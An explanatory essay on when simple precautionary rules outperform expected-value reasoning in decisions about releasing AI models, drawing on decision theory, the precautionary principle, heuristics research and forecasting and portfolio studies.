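# When simple precautionary rules beat expected-value reasoning about AI risk

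## Two ways to decide about a dangerous technology

Expected-value reasoning and precautionary rules are two ways to decide whether to do something that might cause serious harm. Someone using expected value lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone following a precautionary rule restricts an activity when serious harm is possible, without waiting for proof or a precise probability. The dispute over which method to use developed largely around environmental policy and now extends to artificial intelligence, where it remains unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to make trade-offs in deployment decisions "when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify".

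AI companies are already making such decisions. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

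### The release decision as a calculation

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and must either release it now or hold it back. Let b be the gain if the developer releases it and it turns out safe, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability that it does. Holding counts as zero. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p) × b − p × L = b − p × (b + L)

and this is above zero whenever p is below b/(b + L).

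With b = 1 and L = 99, a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a safe release is good, and the threshold is 1%. A developer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% gets an expected value of +0.9 and releases the system. A developer who puts it at 10% gets −9 and does not release. The two can agree on the stakes and the method but still make opposite decisions, because their estimates fall on either side of 1%. If thousands of similar systems had already been released, the record would bring their estimates closer together, but a model more capable than any earlier one has no such record.

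Low estimates are also sensitive to the chance that the analysis behind them is wrong. If the developer's analysis puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis rests on a mistake, in which case the probability is about 20%, then the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. That changes the answer to holding. Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the chance of a mistake, so refining the original analysis would barely change it.

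Counting holding as zero is a simplification that favors caution. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If holding loses h, the threshold rises to (b + h)/(b + L). Even if a delay loses as much as a safe release would gain (h = 1), the threshold only rises from 1% to 2%. When the possible harm is this much larger than the benefit, the loss from delay matters less than the error in p.

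The probability can also change while the developer waits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that safeguards and careful training change the odds. An expected-value calculation can include this change. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.8% today and would be 0.5% after a delay that reduces the value of release by 0.2. Releasing now is worth +0.2, which is better than never releasing, but releasing after the delay is worth +0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, which is better still. So a developer can hold a model back on expected-value grounds alone, and much of what looks like precaution in practice may be expected-value reasoning that includes the option to wait.

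### Holding until danger is out of the question

The alternative is a rule such as "hold the model back unless you can rule out serious danger". Both developers in the example would hold their models back under this rule, assuming that neither can rule the danger out. The rule is a heuristic, meaning a simple decision rule that deliberately leaves out part of the available information. This one leaves out the size of the benefit and any difference between a 2% danger and a 20% one. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, argue that leaving out information can make decisions more robust, since a rule with nothing to fine-tune avoids the large estimation errors that fine-tuning can bring.

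The rule depends on what "rule out" means. If it means a probability of zero, no model will ever pass, since Amodei concedes that risks never reach "precisely zero". A usable version needs a standard of evidence, such as a fixed set of tests that the model must pass or a review in which outside experts look for a credible route to disaster and fail to find one. Choosing that standard requires some of the judgement that the rule seemed to avoid.

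The philosopher Huw Price, writing about public debate over existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival), defends the rule that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. This rule follows from the formula above. If the gain stays at 1, raising the loss from 99 to 999 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, and raising it to 9,999 lowers the threshold to 0.01%. Anyone who accepts the expected-value calculation therefore has to accept Price's rule. He is criticizing commentators who call a disaster unlikely without asking whether it is unlikely enough given its size. The rule restricts only what people may ignore, so it is weaker than a rule about what to forbid. A developer who finds a 2% danger must attend to it, but might do so by adding safeguards and then releasing the technology.

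Decision theorists have two older rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a person got and what the best option would have brought in the same circumstances.

| Option | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if it causes a catastrophe | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
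|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | −99 | −99 | 99 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules favour holding here, but they can disagree when there is more to gain. If the payoff of a safe release rises to 200, maximin still favours holding, because −99 is still worse than 0. Minimax regret now favours release, because holding could mean missing out on 200, while releasing could turn out at most 99 worse than holding. Maximin gives no weight to forgone benefits, however large, and would still favour holding if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. This is one source of the complaint that strict precaution forbids nearly everything.

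### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

How much to trust the calculation depends on what the decision-maker knows. In a situation of risk, as Mousavi and Gigerenzer define it, people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and can work out the best choice. Lotteries are the standard example. The probabilities may come from an object's design, as with dice, or from long counts of past cases, as with the mortality tables behind life insurance. If any of this knowledge is missing, the situation is one of uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is the severe case, in which nobody can confidently state the probabilities or even the possible outcomes.

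The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 gave expected-value reasoning with subjective probabilities its best-known foundation, doubted that it applied everywhere. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points to Savage's idea of a "small world", where the decision-maker has a complete list of future states and of the consequences of each action. Savage thought that even planning a picnic lay outside it. Gigerenzer conjectures that the theory has no authority beyond small worlds. Many economists disagree and use subjective probabilities everywhere; Mousavi and Gigerenzer cite a textbook that openly sets aside the distinction between risk and uncertainty. A developer who must decide about a release this month also has to act on something, and a rough probability may be better than none.

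Rough probabilities do not help, however, with outcomes missing from the list, a problem called unawareness. For advanced AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes events that people can name but cannot assign probabilities to from events that nobody has yet conceived. If the release team has estimated only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the model, any other kind of harm counts as zero in the expected-value sum. Maximin and minimax regret have the same gap because they also consider only the listed outcomes.

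People can still know that their lists tend to be incomplete. The economists Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, treat this as ordinary learning from experience. Someone who kept meeting unforeseen hazards after earlier decisions of the same kind has reason to expect more of them. One way to put that expectation into the table is to add a column for "something we did not think of". *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) does roughly this, with a weighted leftover state that can tip either an expected-value calculation or minimax regret towards the safer option. The weight has to come from a source other than the data on the listed outcomes.

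The extra column is a reason to hold only if holding is a secure option, meaning that its result does not depend on unforeseen hazards. This is doubtful with AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's own use of the model carries dangers too. The developer therefore needs to estimate the danger that release adds. If holding brought a 0.5% chance of the same catastrophe, the threshold for release in the example would rise from 1% to about 1.5%.

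### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and regulators call this family of rules the precautionary principle, and its many versions differ in what they demand. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but it still lets governments consider costs and doesn't require them to ban anything.

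A stronger version came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not mention cost-effectiveness. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and asks for a review of all the alternatives, including no action. The signatories objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt.

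The difference matters most when little is known about the risks. Applied to AI, the Rio wording would let a government require cost-effective security tests for a suspect model before anyone had proved it dangerous, but the developer's failure to prove the model safe would have no consequences by itself. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to show that the model was safe, and uncertainty would count against release. "Hold unless you can rule out serious danger" is a rule of the Wingspread kind.

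How strong Wingspread is depends on how one reads it. Grant and Quiggin note that one could read it as a simple request to count unproven risks, which every mainstream theory of decision already does. A stricter reading faces the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong principle would forbid both regulation and inaction.

### What it means to beat expected value

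A heuristic can never do better than expected-value maximisation by the decision-maker's own estimates, because maximisation picks the option those estimates rank highest. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge this, so they compare the average payoffs of the two methods as calculated by an observer who knows all the relevant possibilities, including those the decision-maker missed. This observer could be the same decision-maker later, when better informed. Here, a heuristic "beats" expected-value reasoning if it gets better results by the observer's calculation.

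By the developer's estimate of 0.1%, holding gives up an expected value of 0.9. An observer who knows of a hazard the developer overlooked, and who puts the true probability at 3%, values release at 1 − 3 = −2, so by the observer's estimate the cautious rule beats the developer's calculation by 2. If the observer instead finds that 0.1% was right, the rule loses by 0.9. Whether a rule beats expected-value reasoning therefore depends on the setting. Mousavi and Gigerenzer call this fit between a decision rule and its environment ecological rationality, and they judge it by success rather than by whether the user's choices are logically consistent.

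One good outcome proves little about whether releasing a model was the right decision. If the true probability of harm is 3%, 97 releases in 100 go well on average, and each of those developers could cite the result as vindication. A fair test covers many cases and counts both kinds of error. In the example, a false alarm (holding back a safe model) is a loss of 1 and a missed danger (releasing a harmful one) is a loss of 99, so 99 false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. Forecasters and investors can collect enough cases for such a test. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, or should want to, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields.

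That evidence supports simple rules, which are not always cautious. "Release as soon as a rival has released something similar" is simple but reckless, while a risk model with hundreds of scenarios and an enormous penalty for human extinction is complex but could lead a developer to hold back every time. Some rules are both simple and cautious. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, and nobody has to estimate a probability to apply that rule. When a crude rule predicts tennis matches or share prices better than a sophisticated model does, using that result to support cautious rules takes a further argument, that people's mistakes about new technology tend towards underestimating the harm.

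## Why ignoring information can improve predictions

In many tests, forecasters who leave out relevant facts predict better than those who use them. The explanation is mostly statistical. Anyone who estimates a quantity from a small sample picks up accidents of that sample along with the real pattern, and a fixed rule avoids this. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, argue that researchers worry a lot about whether a model can represent the truth and too little about how much its predictions depend on which sample was drawn.

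### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a new observation y, which equals a true value t plus random noise e. The noise averages zero and has variance s². The forecaster's prediction m comes from a sample of earlier observations, so a different sample would have produced a different m. Let M be the average of m over all samples of that size the forecaster might have drawn.

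The prediction misses by y − m = (t − m) + e. The noise in the new observation has nothing to do with the old sample, so when the forecaster squares this and takes the average, the cross term comes to zero:

average of (y − m)² = average of (t − m)² + s²

The first term on the right splits again, because t − m = (t − M) + (M − m). Here t − M is a constant and M − m averages zero, so the cross term disappears as before:

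average of (t − m)² = (t − M)² + average of (m − M)²

Putting the two lines together gives

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is t − M, the amount by which the method misses on average. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next. Noise is s², which no method can remove. A method with no bias can still predict badly because variance and noise also contribute to its error.

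In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing flexibility, from a straight line to a polynomial of degree 12. The most flexible curve always fitted the sampled days best, but a degree-4 curve best predicted new observations, and the error rose at lower and higher degrees. They then invented a location where the true pattern was a cubic curve, so a quadratic had to be wrong and a degree-10 curve would be right on average. The quadratic still predicted better because the degree-10 curve changed so much from sample to sample.

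Simplicity is only a rough guide to variance, though. Brighton and Gigerenzer point out that two equations with the same number of adjustable parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, concludes that complex models are sometimes essential. It reviews the success of highly complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting, and the surprising benefits of models with more parameters than data. Anyone defending a simple rule therefore has to show that it keeps variance low in the problem at hand, not just that it has few parameters.

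### A fixed rule against an estimate

Suppose the true size of an effect is 0.8. One forecaster follows a fixed rule and always predicts 1. Another predicts the average of n observations, each with variance 1, and a third predicts the midpoint of the other two predictions. Noise in the outcome adds the same amount to each forecaster's error, so we can ignore it when comparing them.

The rule is always off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, all from bias. The estimate has no bias and a variance of 1/n, so its expected squared error is 1/n. Averaging the two gives a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1/(4n), for an expected squared error of 0.01 + 1/(4n).

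| Observations | Fixed rule | Estimate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The rule is more accurate than the estimate when there are fewer than 25 observations. At 25 their errors are equal, and averaging the two halves the error. But the average is worse than the rule with 5 observations and slightly worse than the estimate with 100.

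Changing conditions do not by themselves favour either method, though people often say that simple rules do well in them. Suppose the true effect falls to 0.2 after the forecaster has collected the data. The rule is now off by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. The old observations still centre on 0.8, so the estimate has a bias of 0.6 and an expected squared error of 0.36 + 1/n, which is smaller than the rule's if there are four or more observations. If the effect had instead risen to 1.2, the rule's error would have been 0.04 and the estimate's 0.16 + 1/n, so the rule would have been more accurate however many old observations there were. To prefer the rule in a changing world, a forecaster needs some reason to think that its built-in assumption will be closer to the truth after the change than the old data will be.

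### Tallying and take-the-best

Psychologists usually test simple rules on paired comparisons, such as which of two football teams will win or which of two cities has more people. The forecaster has several cues, which are pieces of evidence that may favour one side. For a football match, these might be league position, the result of the teams' last game, home advantage and recent goals.

To use tallying, the forecaster first decides which value of each cue favours a team, such as a higher league position. The forecaster then counts the cues in favour of each team, giving every cue the same weight, and picks the team with more, guessing if they are tied.

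To use take-the-best, a forecaster first ranks the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it predicted correctly, counting only those where it favoured one side. A cue that was right four times and wrong once has a validity of 80%. The forecaster then checks the most valid cue. If it favours one team, the forecaster picks that team and ignores the remaining cues. If the teams are level on it, the forecaster moves on to the next cue, and guesses if no cue separates them.

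The two rules can give different predictions. If league position is the most valid cue and favours Germany, but the other three cues favour England, take-the-best picks Germany and tallying picks England.

The standard statistical alternative is multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit past results, taking account of overlap between cues. For example, teams high in the league tend to have scored a lot of goals, so regression has to estimate how much each of these cues adds to the other. In a small sample, a few odd results can change that estimate a lot. Tallying and take-the-best treat each cue separately. Ignoring the overlap adds bias but avoids the variance that comes from estimating it.

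### The 20-dataset comparison

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods on 20 datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook. The subjects ranged from house prices and high-school dropout rates to the sleep of mammals. The researchers split each dataset in half, fitted every method to one half and tested its predictions on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. This procedure, called cross-validation, corrected a flaw in the original 1970s studies of tallying, which had cross-validated regression but not tallying.

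Regression fitted the first half of the data better than either heuristic, but its predictions for the second half were the least accurate. Take-the-best predicted most accurately and looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

The margins were small and depended on how the researchers had prepared the data. They had split each cue at its median, so a house counted only as large or small. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the percentages for this version and for one that kept the full values, where regression and take-the-best tied. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015), a later and larger comparison across 63 datasets, found logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, very slightly ahead.

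| Correct predictions after training on half the objects | 20 datasets, cues cut in two | 20 datasets, full values | 63 datasets, full values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 68% | 76% | 74.7% |
| Tallying | 69% | – | 72.5% |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% | 74.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Keeping the full values improved both regression and take-the-best by more than the gap between them, so on these datasets how the evidence was prepared mattered more than which method was used. A tie is still surprising for take-the-best. Şimşek and Buckmann note that when a cue has many possible values, the first cue checked nearly always separates the two objects, so take-the-best then relies on little more than a single fact.

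The heuristics have a clearer advantage when data are scarce. Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained the methods on two to ten objects, using 19 of the 20 datasets. From three objects upward, take-the-best with full values led by more than five percentage points on average, and it reached 74% with seven objects. With two objects, tallying was slightly ahead. Şimşek and Buckmann also found that tallying was generally the most accurate method early in learning, but it was the least accurate they tested once half the objects were available for training. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a probabilistic version of take-the-best, which beat logistic regression on three of four datasets. On the fourth, which had far more cases, regression won at every sample size except the smallest.

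Heuristics can work with so few cases because they have little to learn. Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time. Seeing one past comparison gives a forecaster a 70% chance of learning which way the cue points. The chance of getting the next comparison right is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. After three comparisons it is about 61%, and it can never exceed 70%. Şimşek and Buckmann calculate that, however reliable the cue is, a single past comparison gets the forecaster to at least 83% of the cue's maximum accuracy.

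Knowing which direction each cue points matters far more than ranking the cues correctly. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained take-the-best on two objects, its accuracy correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the number of directions it got right. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the ranking was at most 0.2 at all the small training sizes. They also asked people to judge from general knowledge which way the cues in ten of the datasets pointed. Using only those judgments, take-the-best did about as well in most of the ten as it would after learning its ranking from half the objects.

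### Where the heuristics win and where they lose

Early work by Einhorn and Hogarth, summarised by Gigerenzer and Brighton, found that tallying does well when the cues together explain half or less of the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer past cases per cue (up to 100 cases for ten cues), and the cues correlate with one another. All of these conditions make regression weights unreliable. Noise obscures the differences between cues, a small sample leaves little data to average over, and the separate effects of correlated cues are hard to distinguish. When cues correlate, the division of weight among them also matters less, so equal weights lose little accuracy.

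The best evidence for take-the-best comes from a test on the populations of German cities. An earlier study had found that neural networks and other complex methods overtook it once they had more than 40% of the cities to learn from. But that study had included the training cities in the test, which favours methods that memorise them. When Brighton repeated the comparison with cross-validation, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. He also tested a version that takes account of overlap between cues by re-ranking the remaining cues after each step, using only the comparisons that earlier cues had left undecided. This version was only about as accurate as the complex methods. The two versions differ only in how they rank cues, so the result links take-the-best's advantage to ignoring overlap.

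The advantage depends on the environment, however. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial worlds in which they knew the true pattern. Take-the-best beat the careful version in the first, where every cue was as closely related to the outcome as possible and the cues differed in how often they separated two objects. It lost in the second, where the cues were uncorrelated and each one outweighed all those below it, even though that structure seems to suit a rule that stops at the first cue and take-the-best had no bias there. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both worlds. A forecaster therefore cannot tell whether a heuristic will win just by checking that it matches the structure of the problem.

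Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from results like these that, beyond some point, more information or computation makes predictions worse. They call this less-is-more, though they don't claim that the least information is best. People usually defend heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. On that view, someone with free information and unlimited time should never use one, but Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that even this person would often do better with a heuristic.

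### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept the test results but dispute the conclusion that discarding information in itself improves predictions. In their view, ordinary regression fails on small samples because it gives the sample too much weight, and the solution is to give it less.

The argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a forecaster starts from a prior (the model's assumptions before any data are included) and updates it with data. A strong prior gives the data little weight. If the prior and the rest of the model are correct, extra information can only help on average.

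To connect this with tallying, they assume that the forecaster knows the direction of each cue but not its weight. Before seeing data, the forecaster treats each weight as a draw from half a bell curve that starts at zero, so small weights are more likely than large ones and none has the wrong sign. The narrower the curve, the stronger the prior. With a very wide curve, the estimates depend almost entirely on the data, as in a regression with the signs fixed. As the curve narrows, the data matter less, and the expected value of each weight approaches the same fraction of the curve's width, √(2/π) or about 0.8. The weights all shrink towards zero, but they also become equal relative to one another, and only their relative sizes affect a paired comparison. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the forecaster therefore gives every cue the same weight, as tallying does.

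Deriving take-the-best requires a second model, which learns the cue directions from data. The prior in this model acts on the corrections that regression makes for overlap between cues. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. As the prior grows stronger, the corrections shrink. At infinite strength they vanish, and each cue's weight depends only on its own record, which is equivalent to its validity. A forecaster who then follows the cue with the strongest signal is using take-the-best, while one who counts how many cues point each way is again using tallying.

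Parpart and colleagues tested many points along the scale on the same 20 datasets, training on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. When the directions were known in advance, some intermediate prior beat tallying in every dataset at every training size. Regression with fixed signs also beat tallying. When the models had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 comparisons, the less-is-more results returned, with tallying beating ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beating it in 18. Intermediate priors still did best in all 20 datasets with the tallying version, and usually did with the take-the-best version.

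This agrees with what Katsikopoulos and colleagues found about cue directions. Regression seems to predict poorly from small samples in large part because it gives some cues weights with the wrong sign. A forecaster who already knows the direction of each cue can rule out those errors, and then has much less reason to ignore differences in weight between cues.

A heuristic can also lose its advantage as data accumulate. In predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. Those comparisons all came from the same 22 houses, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 separate sales would. Parpart and colleagues checked whether this kind of overlap affected their results on the 20 datasets by sampling whole objects instead of pairs. The pattern stayed almost the same but shifted slightly in favour of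 the heuristics.

A more serious limit is that the winning priors were found by trying the whole range of prior strengths on the test data. A better prior than the heuristic's existed in every dataset, but a forecaster with ten comparisons would have had to choose its strength beforehand. Within each dataset, the best strength stayed roughly the same as the sample grew, so someone with experience of a subject could reuse a suitable strength on the next small sample.

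### Predicting without the right prior

The rule-and-estimate example shows how hard it can be to find the right weight. If b is the gap between the rule and the truth, the best weight to put on the data is

b² / (b² + 1/n)

With b = 0.2 and five observations, the best weight on the data is one sixth, which gives the blend an error of 0.033, compared with 0.04 for the rule. Parpart and colleagues are therefore right that giving the data some weight helps. But the forecaster needs b to find the best weight, and anyone who knew b would already know the true effect. Five observations are too few to estimate b well, since their average is typically off by about 0.45, more than twice b. In this example, the blend has a lower error than the rule for any weight on the data between zero and one third, and a higher error above that.

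The best possible method therefore doesn't ignore information, so the strongest version of less-is-more is false. But a forecaster with little data may have no reliable way to find a method that beats the heuristic. This weaker version gives simple rules a practical advantage, though it doesn't justify every simple rule. Always predicting 1 amounts to holding an extremely strong prior, and a forecaster who doesn't know the right prior has reason to doubt that one too. If the true effect were zero, the rule's error would be 1, and a single observation would predict just as well.

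Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, developed a way to limit the damage from choosing the wrong strength. Ridge regression, a common technique, pulls all the weights towards zero, which at high strength comes close to guessing. Their method pulls the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best instead. On the same 20 datasets, with 50 training comparisons, these models predicted well at every strength, because even at the most extreme setting they still followed a sensible heuristic. Models whose weights were pulled towards a scrambled set of regression weights did not have this advantage. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about how far to trust a heuristic and still predict well, if the heuristic is reasonable. The researchers note that with little data it may be impossible to test which heuristic is reasonable, though on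 these datasets the choice between tallying and take-the-best seemed to matter little.

A prior can also be learned from many similar problems. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate thousands of realistic learning problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its salt, fat and protein content, and trained a neural network on them. Across 15 experiments, the network predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models. This suggests that people may bring similar priors to new problems, but the study did not test whether such priors are more accurate than heuristics. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) reports that a network with limited resources arrived at both kinds of heuristic by itself, relying on a single cue when it had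 information about how the cues ranked and weighting them equally when it had only their directions.

A newer paper, *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), tries to restore the stronger claim. It proves that someone who is unsure how reliable their own evidence is should stop after a few good cues, provided that this uncertainty leaves enough room for extreme values. Under a further condition, the resulting choices match those of take-the-best exactly. However, the proof depends on adding a penalty for each extra cue, because each one commits the reasoner more firmly to a view of how reliable the evidence is. Without that penalty, Parpart and colleagues' point still stands, and a correctly specified model gains from every relevant cue.

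Bogdan also ran an experiment with seven language models, varying how long they reasoned before answering. On questions without reliable probabilities, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This is some evidence that longer reasoning can hurt when a reasoner cannot check its own steps. But accuracy on an ethical dilemma depends on what the scorer counts as a good answer. The experiment also varied the length of reasoning, which is only loosely comparable to the number of cues in a regression.

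A developer deciding whether to release an AI system has no past catastrophes to learn weights from, so it has to guess from assumptions and indirect evidence, and those guesses introduce variance. Suppose the developer multiplies three guessed probabilities to get the chance of a catastrophe, and each guess could be three times too high or too low. The product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction, so if the estimate is 1%, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 27%. A developer who follows a rule to hold the model back avoids that variance. Whether the rule's bias is tolerable can't be judged from the 20 datasets, because they covered questions with known answers, such as which house had sold for more.

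## Tests in forecasting, investment and banking

Investors, flu forecasters and bank supervisors have to act before they know the outcome, often while conditions are changing. Researchers have tested simple rules against complex models in all three fields. The banking tests are the most relevant to precaution because the simple rule in banking is also a safety limit.

### Splitting money equally

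In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the best mix of investments, given each asset's expected return, its volatility and how closely it moves with the others. Under the 1/N rule, an investor uses none of these figures and puts an equal share of the money into each of the N available assets. In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared the rule with 14 optimising models, including Markowitz's original and several later versions meant to cope with errors in the estimates. The comparison comes close to a direct test of expected-value reasoning with estimated inputs.

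The researchers tested the models on seven datasets of monthly returns. They estimated each model's inputs from a moving window of past returns, then measured how its portfolio performed on later returns. None of the 14 models consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. The best model minimised volatility and banned short selling (selling borrowed assets), but its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant in any dataset.

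DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with an example. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. When volatilities are equal, Markowitz's method makes each asset's weight proportional to its own expected return minus the correlation times the other's:

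first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second. The investor borrows and sells a large amount of the second asset to buy more of the first. The true expected return of both assets is 8%, so the portfolio's is still 8%, but its volatility has risen from 20% to about 26%.

An error of one percentage point did that, and real errors are larger. With annual volatility of 20%, the average of ten years of returns is typically off by about 6 percentage points (20/√10). Using figures for the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

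Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the poor results of optimised portfolios on short data windows rather than on optimisation. In one of their examples, cited by Collins in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the trailing five-year return in February 2009 was −5.66% for US shares and about 3% for bonds. Using those figures as forecasts means assuming that shares will keep losing money, which no sensible investor would do. Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 portfolios using longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions, and the optimised portfolios usually beat equal splitting.

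The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), restating their case 15 years later, say that preferring 1/N implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless, but DeMiguel and colleagues never claimed that. They used 1/N as a benchmark, said they were not recommending it, and blamed errors in estimating expected returns far more than errors in estimating correlations. Kritzman and colleagues' optimisers beat 1/N partly because they replace a noisy recent estimate with a steadier assumption, which amounts to using a stronger prior.

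Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. With ten-year windows, the original strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from five in the first study. Chance alone would produce about seven at the 10% significance level they used. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets in recent decades. No strategy won on every dataset.

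They also let the models use all past data instead of only the last ten years. On a set of US industry portfolios, this raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's method from 0.06 to 0.39, well above the 0.22 for 1/N. Those data cover 41 years, so the 250-year figure does not hold in every case. On a set of stock-market sectors with only 21 years of data, Markowitz's method still did worse than 1/N, at 0.12 against 0.22.

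Collins used to repeat the 500-year figure but decided to stop. However, he also doubts many of the reported wins for optimisation, because researchers can try many methods on old data and publish the ones that worked. Equal splitting also involves a hidden choice about what counts as one asset. Someone with two bonds and three stocks could divide the money equally among all five, or put half in bonds and half in stocks. The rule doesn't specify which, and the two portfolios carry quite different risks.

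On balance, 1/N is hard to beat when the return history is short and there are many assets, but it can be beaten. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It?*, prove that 1/N becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out. But Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*) find that even modest forecasting ability makes optimising worthwhile.

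### Simple and complex forecasting methods

Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. They write in Wharton Magazine's *Importance of simple forecasting methods* that they tried to contact every living author they cited to check their own reading of the results, and asked for evidence against their conclusion.

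They count a method as simple if decision-makers can easily understand it and how it leads to a forecast and a decision. This standard is sensible for a manager, but it differs from having few numbers to estimate, so the 27% can't be read as the effect of extra variance.

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis had reported similar results since 1979. He is best known for the M competitions, in which teams forecast the same large set of series and the organisers compare their accuracy. In March 2018 he and his colleagues published a comparison of eight machine-learning methods with eight simpler statistical ones. The statistical methods did better, and The Global Treasurer reported the result under the title *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018).

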